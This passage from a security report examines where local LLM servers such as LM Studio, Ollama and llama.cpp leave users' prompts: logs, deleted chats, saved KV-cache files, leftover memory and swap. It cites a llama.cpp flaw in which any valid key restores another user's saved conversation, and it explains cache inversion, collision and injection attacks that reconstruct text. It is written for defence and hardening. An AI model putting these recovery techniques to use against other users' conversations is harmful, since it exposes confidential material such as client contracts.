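| LM Studio | Server logs, by month | `~/.lmstudio/server-logs/` |
| LM Studio | Credentials | `~/.lmstudio/credentials/` and `~/.lmstudio/.internal/lms-key-2` |
| Ollama | Prompts typed at the command line | `~/.ollama/history` |
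| Ollama | Server log | `~/.ollama/logs/server.log`, or `%LocalAppData%\Ollama\server.log` on Windows |
| Ollama in a Docker container | All of Ollama's data | `/var/lib/docker/volumes/ollama/_data` |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the starting command | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` or the PowerShell history |
| Web front ends | Conversations and settings | The SQLite database and its -wal or -journal file |

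These paths can change between versions. Murtuza gives LM Studio's version as 0.3.24, but the installer files listed beside it have 0.2.22 in their names. The file .lmstudio-home-pointer, in the user's home directory, contains the location LM Studio is using. On Linux, Ollama's installer creates a separate account for the server, but the history of typed prompts stays in the home directory of the person who typed them. When Ollama runs as a Linux system service, its log normally goes to the system journal.

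### Why two studies disagree about Ollama

Ibrahim and colleagues tested newer versions of LM Studio and Ollama in 2026. They put a unique random string, called a canary, in each prompt so that any copy could be traced to that prompt, and then searched each program's files for the canaries.

With LM Studio's default settings, a plain-text log contained the canaries, including some from sessions several days earlier. The logSensitiveData setting was on. After it was switched off in http-server-config.json and LM Studio was restarted, the same test found no matches. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, so the setting very likely caused LM Studio to log the prompts.

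LM Studio may well go on saving chat transcripts after a user switches this setting off. The name of the configuration file suggests that the setting controls the log of LM Studio's web server, while the transcripts that Murtuza found are for reopening chats. If Ibrahim and colleagues sent their prompts through the API, there was no chat in the window to save, which would explain why their second search found nothing. Switching the setting off also doesn't remove prompts already in old logs.

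They could also have missed some copies, because they searched for the exact text of each canary, which may not be readable in a compressed file. Murtuza's list includes an API request history in binary files, so an operator who switches off logSensitiveData should also check whether the directory that holds those files is still growing.

For Ollama, Ibrahim and colleagues found no canaries on disk, whereas Murtuza had recovered every typed prompt, most likely because the two studies used Ollama differently. Murtuza typed prompts into the command-line tool, which saves a history, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran an automated test that probably sent them through the API. Murtuza also reports that API prompts don't appear in the history file, so the two studies agree on this point.

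Murtuza also tested a different version of Ollama (0.11.8) from Ibrahim and colleagues (0.20.5), so a change in the program could have contributed. Jeong and colleagues found the same kind of history file in version 0.6.5. The clean result is probably the relevant one for a server that people reach only through a chat page, but the chat page will usually keep its own history.

### What remains after a user deletes a chat

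Users who delete a sensitive chat generally assume it is gone. To test whether it is, Jeong and colleagues created 100 chats in each of five programs and deleted 50 through the program's own menus. They did the same with uploaded files where the program supported them, then searched the disk for the deleted items.

| Program | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
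| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Not supported |

When a user deleted chats, Jan removed them from its history but not from a very detailed log, which also contained users' keys for cloud AI services in plain text. Chatbox periodically backs up the file that holds its chats, so whether a deleted chat survived depended on when the last backup ran. Both Chatbox and Msty left uploaded files in place after the user deleted them.

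The zeros offer limited reassurance because Jeong and colleagues searched only for files and logs that the programs had left behind. They did not try to rebuild deleted files from free disk space or examine Windows' automatic snapshots or memory. Murtuza considers LM Studio's deleted transcripts highly recoverable from free space because their regular structure makes them easy to recognise. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, examines phone memory because local chat apps clear their disk logs when a user deletes a conversation.

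Administrators can run a simpler version of the test themselves by sending a prompt that contains a made-up word, deleting the chat, and searching the program's directories for that word. A match means that deleting the chat left a copy of the text behind. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the text is gone, since a copy might be compressed or in a directory that nobody searched.

### The theft of an AI agent's files

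In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported a theft of this kind of material. Malware had copied a victim's directory for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs and carries out tasks on its user's computer. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program that criminals have used since 2018.

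According to Hudson Rock, the malware searched the computer for file types and directory names often associated with secrets, and had no special feature for OpenClaw. It took a configuration file with the victim's email address and an access token, and another with a private key that could let an attacker impersonate the device. It also took the agent's memory files, which Hudson Rock believes probably contained daily activity, private messages and calendar entries.

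Hudson Rock sells information about such infections, so it has a commercial interest in presenting this one as a milestone. But it published screenshots of the stolen files, and the technique is ordinary. The case involved an agent on one infected machine, not LM Studio or Ollama, but malware of this type could collect LM Studio's transcripts just as easily, since they are also readable files in a directory with a predictable name.

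Disk encryption would not have prevented the theft, because the malware ran under the user's account while the disk was unlocked. It would have protected the same files if someone had stolen the computer while it was switched off.

An application could encrypt its own transcripts, but it would need the key each time a user opened a chat. If every program running under the same account can access the key, malware running under that account can look for it. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write modules that decrypt AI agents' files, as they already do for the Chrome browser. Running the serving program under its own account protects the transcripts better.

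After an infection, the owner can replace a stolen token or key within minutes but can't revoke a stolen conversation, so it helps to keep few conversations on the disk.

### Keeping fewer records for less time

The easiest way to protect conversation records is to not create them. In LM Studio, an operator can switch off logSensitiveData and restart the program. In Ollama, debugging should stay off in normal use, and the OLLAMA_NOHISTORY setting stops the command-line tool from saving what people type. llama.cpp users can enter prompts in interactive mode instead of putting them in the starting command. On Linux, this also hides the prompts from other users, who can often see the full command in the list of running programs.

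Faults are harder to investigate without a conversation log. If a user complains that the model gave dangerous advice, an administrator can't check what it said. One compromise is to record who made each request, when, with which model, and whether it succeeded, but leave out the text. Ollama's normal server log already works much like this, though it identifies callers by network address, not by name. Operators can also turn on full logging for an hour while they reproduce a fault, then delete the log.

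People usually want some chat history, so a time limit is more realistic than a ban. LM Studio makes this fairly easy because it sorts server logs into monthly directories and names each transcript after the chat's start time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970. For example, 1767225600000.json holds a chat that began at midnight UTC on 1 January 2026. A scheduled job can delete everything older than, say, 30 days, but it should go by the date each file was last changed so that it keeps old chats people still use. For logs in the Linux system journal, MaxRetentionSec limits how long entries are kept.

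The deletion job must also cover the document caches and the API request history, or it will delete the chat transcript but leave copies of the documents used in the chat, such as a contract. Backups need the same limit. If the server deletes chats after 30 days but the backup system keeps copies for a year, the actual retention period is about thirteen months.

### Deletion on solid-state drives

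Deleting a file normally removes its name and marks its space as free, but leaves the contents on the drive. An administrator could overwrite that space with zeros on an older magnetic disk, but overwriting is unreliable on the solid-state drives that most AI servers have.

A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory, which wears out with use. To spread the wear, the drive's controller writes each new version of a block to a different place and updates its internal map. Overwriting a log with zeros may therefore leave the old text elsewhere in the flash. The drive also has spare capacity that the server can't address. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash that offers its user only 900 GB. Old data can be anywhere in the full 1,024 GB.

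*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, is the current US government guidance on erasing storage and was completed in September 2025. In the July 2025 public draft, NIST warned that overwriting cannot reliably remove all earlier data from flash. It also advised against the old habit of overwriting a disk many times, because this adds very little protection.

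One alternative is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data so that whatever remains on the drive is unreadable, wherever the controller has put it. According to NIST's draft, this usually takes a fraction of a second, while other methods can take far longer on a large drive. But it works only if the data was encrypted before it first reached the drive and every copy of the key is destroyed. If an organisation ran its AI server for six months before turning on encryption, the flash may still hold readable fragments from that period.

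The draft is more cautious about software encryption such as LUKS than about drives that encrypt themselves. Software often stores its keys on the same drive, where it can't reliably erase them. With LUKS, an administrator can wipe the keyslots with one command, but the controller may keep an old copy of the header in flash that the command doesn't reach. That old keyslot is useless without the passphrase or the TPM's key. An administrator retiring a drive should therefore clear the TPM, destroy any written passphrase and delete backups of the header. NIST advises combining cryptographic erasure with another method unless the organisation is confident about all copies of the keys. The drive's own erase command is a sensible second method, and shredding or incineration is an option if the drive has failed. NIST (2025) announced that the final version expands the guidance on cryptographic erasure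 and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

Destroying a disk's only encryption key erases everything on the disk, so an operator can't use this method to remove only last month's logs from a working server. One solution is to store each month's logs in a separate encrypted volume with its own key, then destroy that key when the retention period ends. The key must be stored where the operator can reliably erase it, such as in a hardware security module, because a key file on the same solid-state drive would be as hard to erase as the logs.

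In its draft, NIST describes a similar approach for self-encrypting drives but prefers erasing the whole device where possible, because data can spread outside the area meant to be erased. On an AI server, this can happen through swap and temporary files, for example. A separate key for every month is probably too much work for a small office. Deleting old files on an encrypted disk leaves fragments, but a thief can't read them without the key, and that will usually be enough protection until the office retires the drive.

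### When an organisation must keep its logs

Some organisations are not free to delete these records. NIST's draft advises owners to consult their privacy and records officers before erasing anything, and notes that US federal agencies may destroy federal records only by legal procedures. The NSA's guidance also recommends keeping logs for security. Deleting logs reduces what an intruder can steal, but it also removes evidence that investigators could use after a break-in.

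Litigation can override a deletion schedule. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If records are lost because it didn't, and they can't be recovered or replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order remedies. The harshest are reserved for parties that meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company that learns of a dispute over a contract should therefore pause automatic deletion for the staff who worked on that contract. The schedule can usually continue for everyone else.

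In US health care, state law mostly determines how long a clinic must keep medical records. HIPAA requires clinics to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but not to keep the full text of every exchange with a model. If a doctor copies the model's summary into a patient's file, that summary becomes part of the record and the clinic has to keep it. It is less clear whether the prompt that produced it is also part of the record, and a clinic should settle this with its lawyers before it sets a 30-day limit.

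These duties are a good reason to keep certain records, but they don't require leaving them in a directory that every program under the user's account can read. The server can encrypt each required record with a public key and send it to an archive. Only the matching private key can decrypt the records, and the organisation keeps that key on another machine. Malware that later infects the server can read new conversations as they arrive, but it can't decrypt the archived records.

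An archive meant as evidence must also show whether anyone has changed it. Murtuza suggests that vendors offer secure logging as an option and link its entries with hashes:

hash of this entry = SHA-256(hash of previous entry, text of this entry)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and so does every later one. The organisation has to keep a recent hash somewhere an intruder can't reach, or the intruder could alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. When the oldest entries reach the end of their retention period, the organisation can delete them and keep only the hash of the last one deleted, which is enough to check the entries that remain.

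## Saved conversation state that another user could restore

Besides any chat transcripts, a server can save a conversation to a file as a KV cache. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one user of a llama.cpp server could load a conversation that another user had saved, even though each had a separate key.

### What llama.cpp writes to the file

Suppose the lawyer comes back after lunch with another question about a long contract. If the server no longer has the KV cache for the contract, the GPU has to process the whole text again before it can start answering. The server's 8 GiB cache in ordinary memory has room for about 11 idle conversations of 10,000 tokens with gpt-oss-120b. *llama.cpp + MemKV*, product documentation from the storage company MinIO, therefore overstates the problem when it says that the GPU repeats this processing at every turn because llama.cpp keeps the cache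 only in GPU memory. Saving to disk is useful when more people share the server, or when conversations have to survive a restart.

An operator enables saving by setting the server's `--slot-save-path` option to a directory. A slot is the server's workspace for one active conversation. According to Debian's copy of the server documentation, a client saves a conversation by sending a slot number and a file name, and restores it the same way. In the documentation's example, the server saves 1,745 tokens as a 14.3 MB file in 50 milliseconds and loads them in 43 milliseconds.

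The example must come from a small model, since its saved state takes up only about 8 kB per token. By the formula given earlier, the file for a 10,000-token conversation with gpt-oss-120b would be about 0.7 GiB. It would load in a little over 2 seconds at the speed in the example.

Most of the file consists of keys and values, which a person can't read as text, but llama.cpp also saves the list of the conversation's tokens in it. Each token is stored as a number, and the model's GGUF file contains the table for turning those numbers back into text. Someone who copies both files can therefore recover the contract with a short script, without running the model. According to the documentation of a third-party library, ion7-labs' *ion7-core / context.state*, a related type of file stores tokens so that a program loading it can recover the original prompt along with the cache.

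### Two clients with different keys

Ibrahim and colleagues set up a llama.cpp server with two clients. Each client had its own valid API key, a secret string that authorizes a program to use the server. In each trial, the first client saved a conversation containing a new canary. The second client then asked the server to restore that conversation and the model to continue it.

| Model | Conversation restored | Secret repeated by the model |
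|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| All four | 200 of 200 | 126 of 200 |

Phi-4's low figure doesn't make it a safe choice. The server had already loaded the other client's conversation in every trial, and how much it revealed depended on what the model wrote next. A user who asked direct questions about the earlier conversation might well learn more.

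This happens because the server checks that a key is valid but not that the client requesting a saved conversation is the one that saved it. Any valid key therefore works for any file in the save directory. The change that introduced the feature, *llama : save and restore kv cache for single seq id*, also added strict validation of file names, which should stop clients from using the feature to open files elsewhere on the machine.

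The researchers controlled both clients, so the second one could know which file to request. A real attacker would have to know or guess the name, which is easy if an application names the files after its users and practically impossible if it uses long random names. Random names may not be enough, however, because a save request identifies the conversation only by its slot number. Based on the documented interface, a client could probably save whatever conversation is in slot 0 under a name it chose, then restore it.

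In many offices, staff have no key of their own and use a chat page that sends every request to llama.cpp with one shared key. They can restore a colleague's conversation only if the chat page allows it. The flaw matters most where people connect their own scripts or code editors directly to llama.cpp.

There seems to be no fix yet. Ibrahim and colleagues reported their findings to the affected maintainers but mention no patch for this flaw, and there appears to be no public advisory. They tested only one version of llama.cpp. The options that Debian listed in August 2026 let an operator set several keys but not tie saved files to any of them. It is safest for now to assume that every key opens every saved conversation.

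Write access to the save directory is dangerous too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in builds b4882 to b9058 that lets a specially crafted file corrupt the server's memory when restored, and possibly run an attacker's code. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) covers a related flaw, fixed in build b8487, that leaks pieces of server memory into the logs. Both attacks require write access to the directory, which another program running under the server's account would normally have.

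Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten flaws in llama.cpp, including these. They could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and five of the ten still had no patch on 1 June 2026, so operators shouldn't count on a quick fix for the missing ownership check.

### Recovering text from keys and values alone

Other programs may store the keys and values without a list of tokens. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested whether those numbers are enough to reconstruct a conversation. They tried three attacks on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The attacker needs the cache and the model's weights. A thief who takes a local server's unencrypted disk gets both, and the weights are often already public.

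The inversion attack uses algebra. In the model's first layer, the value *v* stored for a token is the token's own vector *x* multiplied by a matrix of weights *W*:

*v = xW*, so *x = vW*⁻¹

The attacker computes *x* and looks up which token has that vector. This recovered almost everything from the older LLaMA-7B. The attack fails on most newer models, in which several query heads share each key-value head. Their matrices shrink the vector, so the calculation usually can't be reversed. gpt-oss-120b also shares heads, so the attack would probably fail on it.

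In the collision attack, the attacker instead runs a copy of the model, tries candidate tokens for the first position, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen ones. The right token normally gives a much closer match than the others, so the attacker keeps it and moves to the next position. The cached keys from any one layer are enough. Testing the model's most likely tokens first speeds up the search. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, trying only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds per layer and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

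In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The attack requires the cache from every layer. The second client in the llama.cpp experiment did much the same thing.

Luo and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how closely its meaning matched the original's. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores below 0.1 are no better than random text. The ranges below cover the first, middle and last layers.

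| Attack | LLaMA-3.1-8B, attacker has the exact weights | Fine-tuned version, attacker has only the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, first layer | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Collision | 0.65–0.87 | 0.49–0.64 |
| Collision, calibrated on known prompts | 1.00 | 0.26–0.89 |
| Injection | 0.62 | 0.61 |

An organisation that fine-tunes a public model therefore can't rely on keeping its own version secret. But unrelated weights are useless to the attacker. When Luo and colleagues used LLaMA-7B's weights to attack a cache from LLaMA-2-7B, every score was below 0.1.

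None of the seven models was close to gpt-oss-120b in size. Each guess takes more compute on a larger model, but the collision attack does not depend on the model being small. Long prompts may not be much safer either. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

### KV-Cloak and ordinary encryption

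Luo and colleagues propose a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache in blocks. For a block of keys *K*, the server stores

*K′ = SP(K + A)M*

where *S* and *M* are secret matrices, *A* is a secret mask and *P* shuffles the block's rows in a new random order each time. The server can undo the scrambling, so the model's answers barely change. With KV-Cloak in place, all three attacks scored about as badly as random text. Adding random noise to the cache worked much worse. It cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on a general-knowledge test from 0.67 to 0.28, and the calibrated collision attack still recovered nearly everything from the middle and last layers.

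The KV-Cloak paper rejects ordinary encryption as too slow. In its test, AES took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte and KV-Cloak took 15. But the test used a serial PyTorch program with no custom GPU code. Linux disk encryption also uses AES, and at the speed in Red Hat's test it would handle a 0.7 GiB conversation in less than a tenth of a second. KV-Cloak is meant for cloud services that constantly move caches out of protected memory while the model is answering. A local server that writes a file when someone leaves a conversation has much more time to encrypt it.

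KV-Cloak may also be easier to break than its inventors suggest. They call finding the secret matrices infeasible because they estimate it takes on the order of *(b²d + bd²) × b!* steps, where *b* is the number of tokens in a block and *d* is the head size. For blocks of 16 tokens and a head size of 128, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which a cluster of modern GPUs could perform in hours. Blocks of 32 tokens would make the attack completely infeasible. For files on disk, AES is the better choice because it is fast enough and cryptographers have studied it for decades.

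### Caches shared between users

Even with slot saving turned off, one user may be able to learn what another has submitted. llama.cpp reuses cached work in memory when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, which makes the answer start sooner. With Qwen3.5-9B, Ibrahim and colleagues waited 47 milliseconds for the first token when the server had already processed the opening text, and 1,150 milliseconds when it hadn't. They could tell the two cases apart every time for all four models, even over an internet connection. Another user could test whether someone had recently submitted a particular contract, but only if they already had its opening text.

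Luo and colleagues consider such guessing impractical on systems like vLLM, which by default reuse the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are some 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. That argument is good for unknown text but much weaker for a standard letter in which only the client's name is missing. The simplest defence is to reuse the cache only within one user's session, but this loses much of the speed gain (*CachePrune*, 2026). A law firm would probably lose less than most, since its clients' documents have little text in common.

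Larger installations also share caches through storage. LMCache, an open-source add-on for vLLM, can move KV caches from the GPU to ordinary memory, a local disk or a storage server. vLLM lets an application attach a "salt", a string chosen for a user or group, to each request, so that only requests with the same salt share entries in its GPU cache. The salt doesn't encrypt the cache, and Luo and colleagues write that services almost always store KV caches unencrypted. An operator should therefore assume that LMCache's files are readable unless the disk or storage service encrypts them. The operator also has to check that the salt still separates users once the cache moves to disk, and set a schedule for deleting the files.

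MinIO offers a cache store called MemKV for llama.cpp servers, including multi-tenant ones. llama.cpp normally rewrites a conversation's whole file at every save. MinIO's modified version splits the conversation into chunks and stores any chunk that conversations share only once. This saves space but complicates deletion, because the store can't remove a shared chunk while another conversation still uses it.

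MinIO's *KV Store ABI* describes the interface between the serving program and its storage, which can be anything from a local file system to networked flash drives. The program stores bytes under a hash and later fetches them with the same hash. As summarized there, neither operation involves a user's identity, an encryption key or an expiry date, so access control, encryption and expiry would have to come from the storage system or the application. A buyer should get written answers from the vendor on all three before storing client material.

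### Safer ways to save conversations

The easiest protection is to leave slot saving off, which is the default. Most small offices lose little by doing so, because llama.cpp's memory cache holds recent conversations and the chat page usually keeps the text, which the model can process again.

An operator who needs saved conversations can put a gateway between the users and llama.cpp, a small program that holds the only API key, records who saved each file and refuses restore requests from anyone else. Network rules must prevent users from bypassing it. Running a separate server process for each user, with its own account and save directory, gives stronger separation, but each process may need its own copy of the model in GPU memory. Separate processes are realistic for two departments using a small model, but not for 50 lawyers using gpt-oss-120b.

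The gateway can also encrypt each saved file with a separate key for each user, then delete the unencrypted copy. llama.cpp should write the unencrypted copy to a memory-backed directory (tmpfs), because a solid-state drive can't reliably erase it. Linux may still move the contents of tmpfs to swap when memory runs short, unless the operator mounts it with the `noswap` option, available since kernel 6.4. The directory also needs a size limit, since saved files take up memory.

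Saved files also need an expiry date. Debian's August 2026 manual lists no option that deletes them after a set time. The server's "erase" command clears the slot's cache, not the saved file, according to Debian's copy of the documentation. On most Linux systems, a one-line rule for systemd-tmpfiles can delete anything older than a day. Because the server can rebuild a lost cache from the text, this limit can be much shorter than the one for transcripts, and backups can skip the directory. An operator who switches to another model should delete all the saved files immediately, since the new model can't use them but anyone with the old model's vocabulary can still read them.

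## Prompts that stay in memory and reach the disk through swap

Prompts can remain in the serving program's memory even after an operator turns off logging and slot saving. They should disappear when the program stops or the power fails. But when memory runs short, Linux moves some data from memory to swap on the disk, where prompts can stay for months.

### Thirteen copies of every prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues sent prompts containing canaries to llama.cpp, waited for each answer to finish, and then searched a snapshot of the program's memory. Every prompt had left 13 or 14 readable copies in all three runs.

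They then put twelve users' sessions through the same process, one after another, and took a single snapshot at the end. The snapshot contained 110 copies of prompts, from 11 of the 12 users. If each user had left 13 copies, there would have been 156, so later requests had probably overwritten about 30% of them. A busier server might overwrite more. With only twelve users, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users whose prompts can be recovered is wide, from 65% to 98.5%.

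The debugger traces show that llama.cpp leaves copies of a prompt in memory when it adds template text and the string outgrows its buffer. The program copies the string to a larger buffer and releases the old one without erasing it. The traces also show that reading the web request and filling in the template create temporary objects, each with its own copy of the text. llama.cpp discards these objects within moments, but the memory allocator, the part of the C library that hands out memory, keeps the released space for later use. The old text stays there until something overwrites it.

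Most programs leave old data in memory because erasing it takes time and usually has no benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote a patch that clears some of the request buffers and the KV cache after use, then repeated the twelve-user test.

| After twelve users | Original llama.cpp | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 | 11 |
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Size of the memory regions containing them | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB |

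The patch left less text behind but protected none of the 11 users, because a prompt can be read from a single surviving copy. The hard part is finding every place where the program copies a prompt. Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle, since clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6% on each of four models, although that measurement doesn't include the rest of the patch.

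An operator can clear some of this memory without modifying llama.cpp. The `MALLOC_PERTURB_` setting makes the standard Linux allocator overwrite memory with a fixed pattern when a program allocates or releases it. It is a debugging aid, and it can't overwrite text that the program hasn't released, such as a conversation in the prompt cache.

Running part of the model on a GPU didn't help either. With some of Qwen3.5-9B's layers on the GPU, Ibrahim and colleagues found nine canaries in ordinary memory after one request, and the same nine after ten idle seconds. After two more requests, they found all 16 they had inserted. They didn't test a model that runs entirely on the GPU, like Senges's. But llama.cpp handles the request text in ordinary memory on such a server too, so it probably also leaves copies there.

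When the researchers stopped the server, they found no canaries in the memory regions that had belonged to it. Restarting the serving program every night therefore limits the prompts left in its memory to one day's worth, but the model has to be reloaded each time. The physical memory may keep the text a little longer. Linux clears a page before giving it to another program, and the boot option `init_on_free=1` makes Linux clear it as soon as a program frees it. Neither erases anything already in swap.

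### From leftover memory to the disk

Reading a running program's memory takes administrator rights or, on some systems, a program under the same account. Ubuntu's default settings block most of those programs too, because they let an ordinary program inspect only programs that it started itself. Swap adds the thief to the list of readers. The lawyer's contract could get there as follows:

1. llama.cpp copies the contract into anonymous memory. At 40 kB, each copy fills about ten pages of 4 KiB.
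2. llama.cpp releases some of the copies, but the allocator keeps their pages. As far as the kernel's records show, the pages still belong to a running program and might contain something it needs.
3. Another job on the server uses up the free memory. The kernel drops file pages, including mapped weights, and looks for anonymous pages that no program has used recently.
4. The kernel writes those pages to swap and reuses the memory. Huawei Cloud's documentation notes that this costs much more than dropping cached files.
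5. When llama.cpp exits, the kernel marks its swap space as free. The contract stays on the disk until other data overwrites it.

Leftover copies are good candidates in step 3 because no program is reading them. Their memory pages may end up scattered across the swap partition, but each holds about 700 words of English, so a thief who finds just one could read one or two printed pages of the contract.

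Idle conversations in llama.cpp's prompt cache can also reach the disk through swap. *server : host-memory prompt caching* (ggerganov, 2025), the change that introduced this cache, describes how the server compares each new prompt with the cached ones to find a matching beginning. The server therefore has to keep the cached prompts' tokens, and a thief could turn these back into text, as with a saved slot file.

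The evidence for this route is indirect, because Ibrahim and colleagues searched live memory, not swap, and the rest is inferred from how llama.cpp, the allocator and the kernel work. An administrator can test it on a spare machine by sending a prompt with a made-up word and then running a program that needs a lot of memory. The `VmSwap` line in `/proc/<process number>/status` shows how much of llama.cpp's memory is in swap. Once that number rises, a search of the raw swap partition may find the word. A failed search doesn't rule out the leak, because the kernel may have swapped out other pages.

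### When the weights are ordinary memory too

If llama.cpp loads the model without memory mapping, the weights go into anonymous memory, and when memory runs short the kernel must write them to swap before it can free the space. On a server that runs the model on its CPU, up to 59 GiB of gpt-oss-120b's weights could compete with the prompts for swap space.

Readable pieces of a proprietary model could reach an unencrypted swap partition, even if the vendor encrypted the model file. This hardly matters for a public model.

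Even when a model runs entirely on the GPU, mapping its weights file can fill ordinary memory with the file's pages until the program exits, as Lin (2026) explains in *fix: auto-disable mmap when all layers offloaded to GPU*. Without mapping, llama.cpp reads the weights through a temporary buffer and frees it after copying them to the GPU. Lin proposed turning mapping off automatically for models that run entirely on the GPU. That would reduce the memory use an administrator sees, but the kernel could have dropped those pages anyway.

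The setting was recently renamed. According to Mozilla.ai's *CLI Arguments and Flags*, written for a packaged version of llama.cpp called llamafile, `--no-mmap` is now `--load-mode none` and `--mlock` is now `--load-mode mmap+mlock`. llama.cpp itself stopped accepting the old flags in build b11100, so an old startup script may fail after an update. The default is now `auto`. According to the release notes for localLLM, a package that uses llama.cpp, this mode maps the model where the device supports it and otherwise reads it normally.

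Debian's manual describes the `mlock` modes as forcing the system to keep the model in RAM, which doesn't cover the lawyer's contract in the prompt. Locking the model can even make prompts more likely to reach swap. The kernel can't drop locked weights, so when memory runs short it has to take more from everything else, including the prompts.

### Provos and the origin of encrypted swap

In *Encrypting Virtual Memory* (2000), Niels Provos examined swap partitions on several machines at the University of Michigan and found login passwords, emails, encryption pass phrases and histories of typed commands. The passwords included Provos's current one and older ones unused for months. In a January 2000 message to a developers' mailing list, *Inhibiting swapping with mlock*, Provos also mentioned old chat conversations and said the data survived several shutdowns.

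A program that read a file from an encrypted file system could still leave the decrypted text in swap. Provos considered erasing swap pages as soon as programs finished with them, but this required extra writes to a slow disk and would fail if a thief cut the power before the erasing was done.

Provos modified OpenBSD to encrypt each page on its way to swap, using keys kept only in memory. The system divided swap into 512 KB sections, each with its own random 128-bit key and a count of the pages in use. When the count reached zero, the system deleted the key, which made everything in that section unreadable without shutting down the machine or erasing the disk.

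The keys for 256 MB of swap took up 14 KB of memory. At the same rate, an 8 GiB swap partition would need about 450 KB, a trivial amount today.

Swap encryption made a program that read back swapped memory take about 14% longer on Provos's 333 MHz computer. An image-processing job went from 145 to 147 seconds in one test, but from 179 to 276 seconds in another that needed more memory. Current processors have dedicated instructions for AES, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on a modern server. Heavy swapping would slow the model badly with or without encryption.

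The usual, simpler method on Linux is to encrypt the whole swap partition with dm-crypt, using one random key that the system generates at startup and never saves. After a restart, nobody can read the old contents. But the key lasts until the server shuts down, so if a machine has run for six months, an administrator can still decrypt whatever remains in swap from that period.

A random swap key is useful even if the disk is already encrypted. Swap inside a LUKS partition uses the permanent volume key, so an intruder who steals that key with the swapped-disk attack could also read old prompts from swap. The attack requires a restart, which destroys a random swap key.

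### Hibernation, snapshots and virtual machines

Hibernation saves the contents of memory to disk and switches the machine off. Linux normally writes this memory image to swap, including the leftover copies of prompts. The manual page *mlock(2)* warns that suspending a laptop, and some desktops, saves a copy of memory to disk even if a program has locked its memory. Rack servers rarely hibernate, but a workstation might. An administrator can prevent hibernation with `AllowHibernation=no` in systemd's `sleep.conf`, and should also turn off the two related modes, hybrid sleep and suspend-then-hibernate.

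GPU memory can also reach the disk. NVIDIA's Linux driver has an option to save it to a temporary file when the machine sleeps, and on an AI server that memory contains the KV cache. The directory for this file needs to be on an encrypted disk.

A virtual machine snapshot that includes memory writes all of that memory to a file on the host or a storage server, including the prompts and the random key for any encrypted swap. The snapshot is taken from outside the virtual machine, so settings inside the machine don't prevent it. A disk-only snapshot omits the memory but includes the swap partition, which is unreadable if the virtual machine encrypts it with a random key.

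The host may also run short of memory and swap out parts of its guests. On a Linux host, a guest's memory is normally the anonymous memory of one large program. The host can't distinguish the pages that the guest could reread from a file, so it may write both weights and prompts to its own swap. Locking memory inside the guest doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the guest's kernel from swapping that memory out.

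The host therefore also needs encrypted swap, or a setting that locks the guest's memory, such as `<locked/>` in the memory section of a libvirt configuration. If the guest directly uses a physical GPU, the host normally has to lock the guest's memory anyway so that the GPU can read and write it safely. The risk is greater for a guest that runs a small model on the CPU or hosts only the chat page.

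### Settings for Linux, Windows and macOS

| Control | Example setting | Prompts in swap on a stolen disk | Hibernation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | `swapoff -a`, and remove the swap line from `/etc/fstab` | None, apart from old contents | Not possible | The kernel kills a program if memory runs out |
| No swap for one service | `MemorySwapMax=0` | None from that service | Still saves them | Other services lose memory sooner |
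| Locked memory | A call to `mlockall()` in the program | None from locked memory | Still saves them | Someone has to change the program |
| Swap with a random key | A line in `/etc/crypttab` | Unreadable after power-off | Not possible with this swap | A running system can still decrypt it |
| Compressed swap in memory (zram) | `zram-size = ram / 4` | None, unless zram has a disk behind it | Needs separate disk space | Uses the memory it is meant to save |
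| Windows | `fsutil behavior set encryptpagingfile 1` | Unreadable after power-off | Turn off with `powercfg /h off` | Needs a restart |
| macOS | On by default | Encrypted | Turn off with `pmset -a hibernatemode 0` | None worth mentioning |

Turning off swap doesn't erase prompts already written to it. If the partition wasn't encrypted, they remain readable, and they are as hard to remove from a solid-state drive as old logs.

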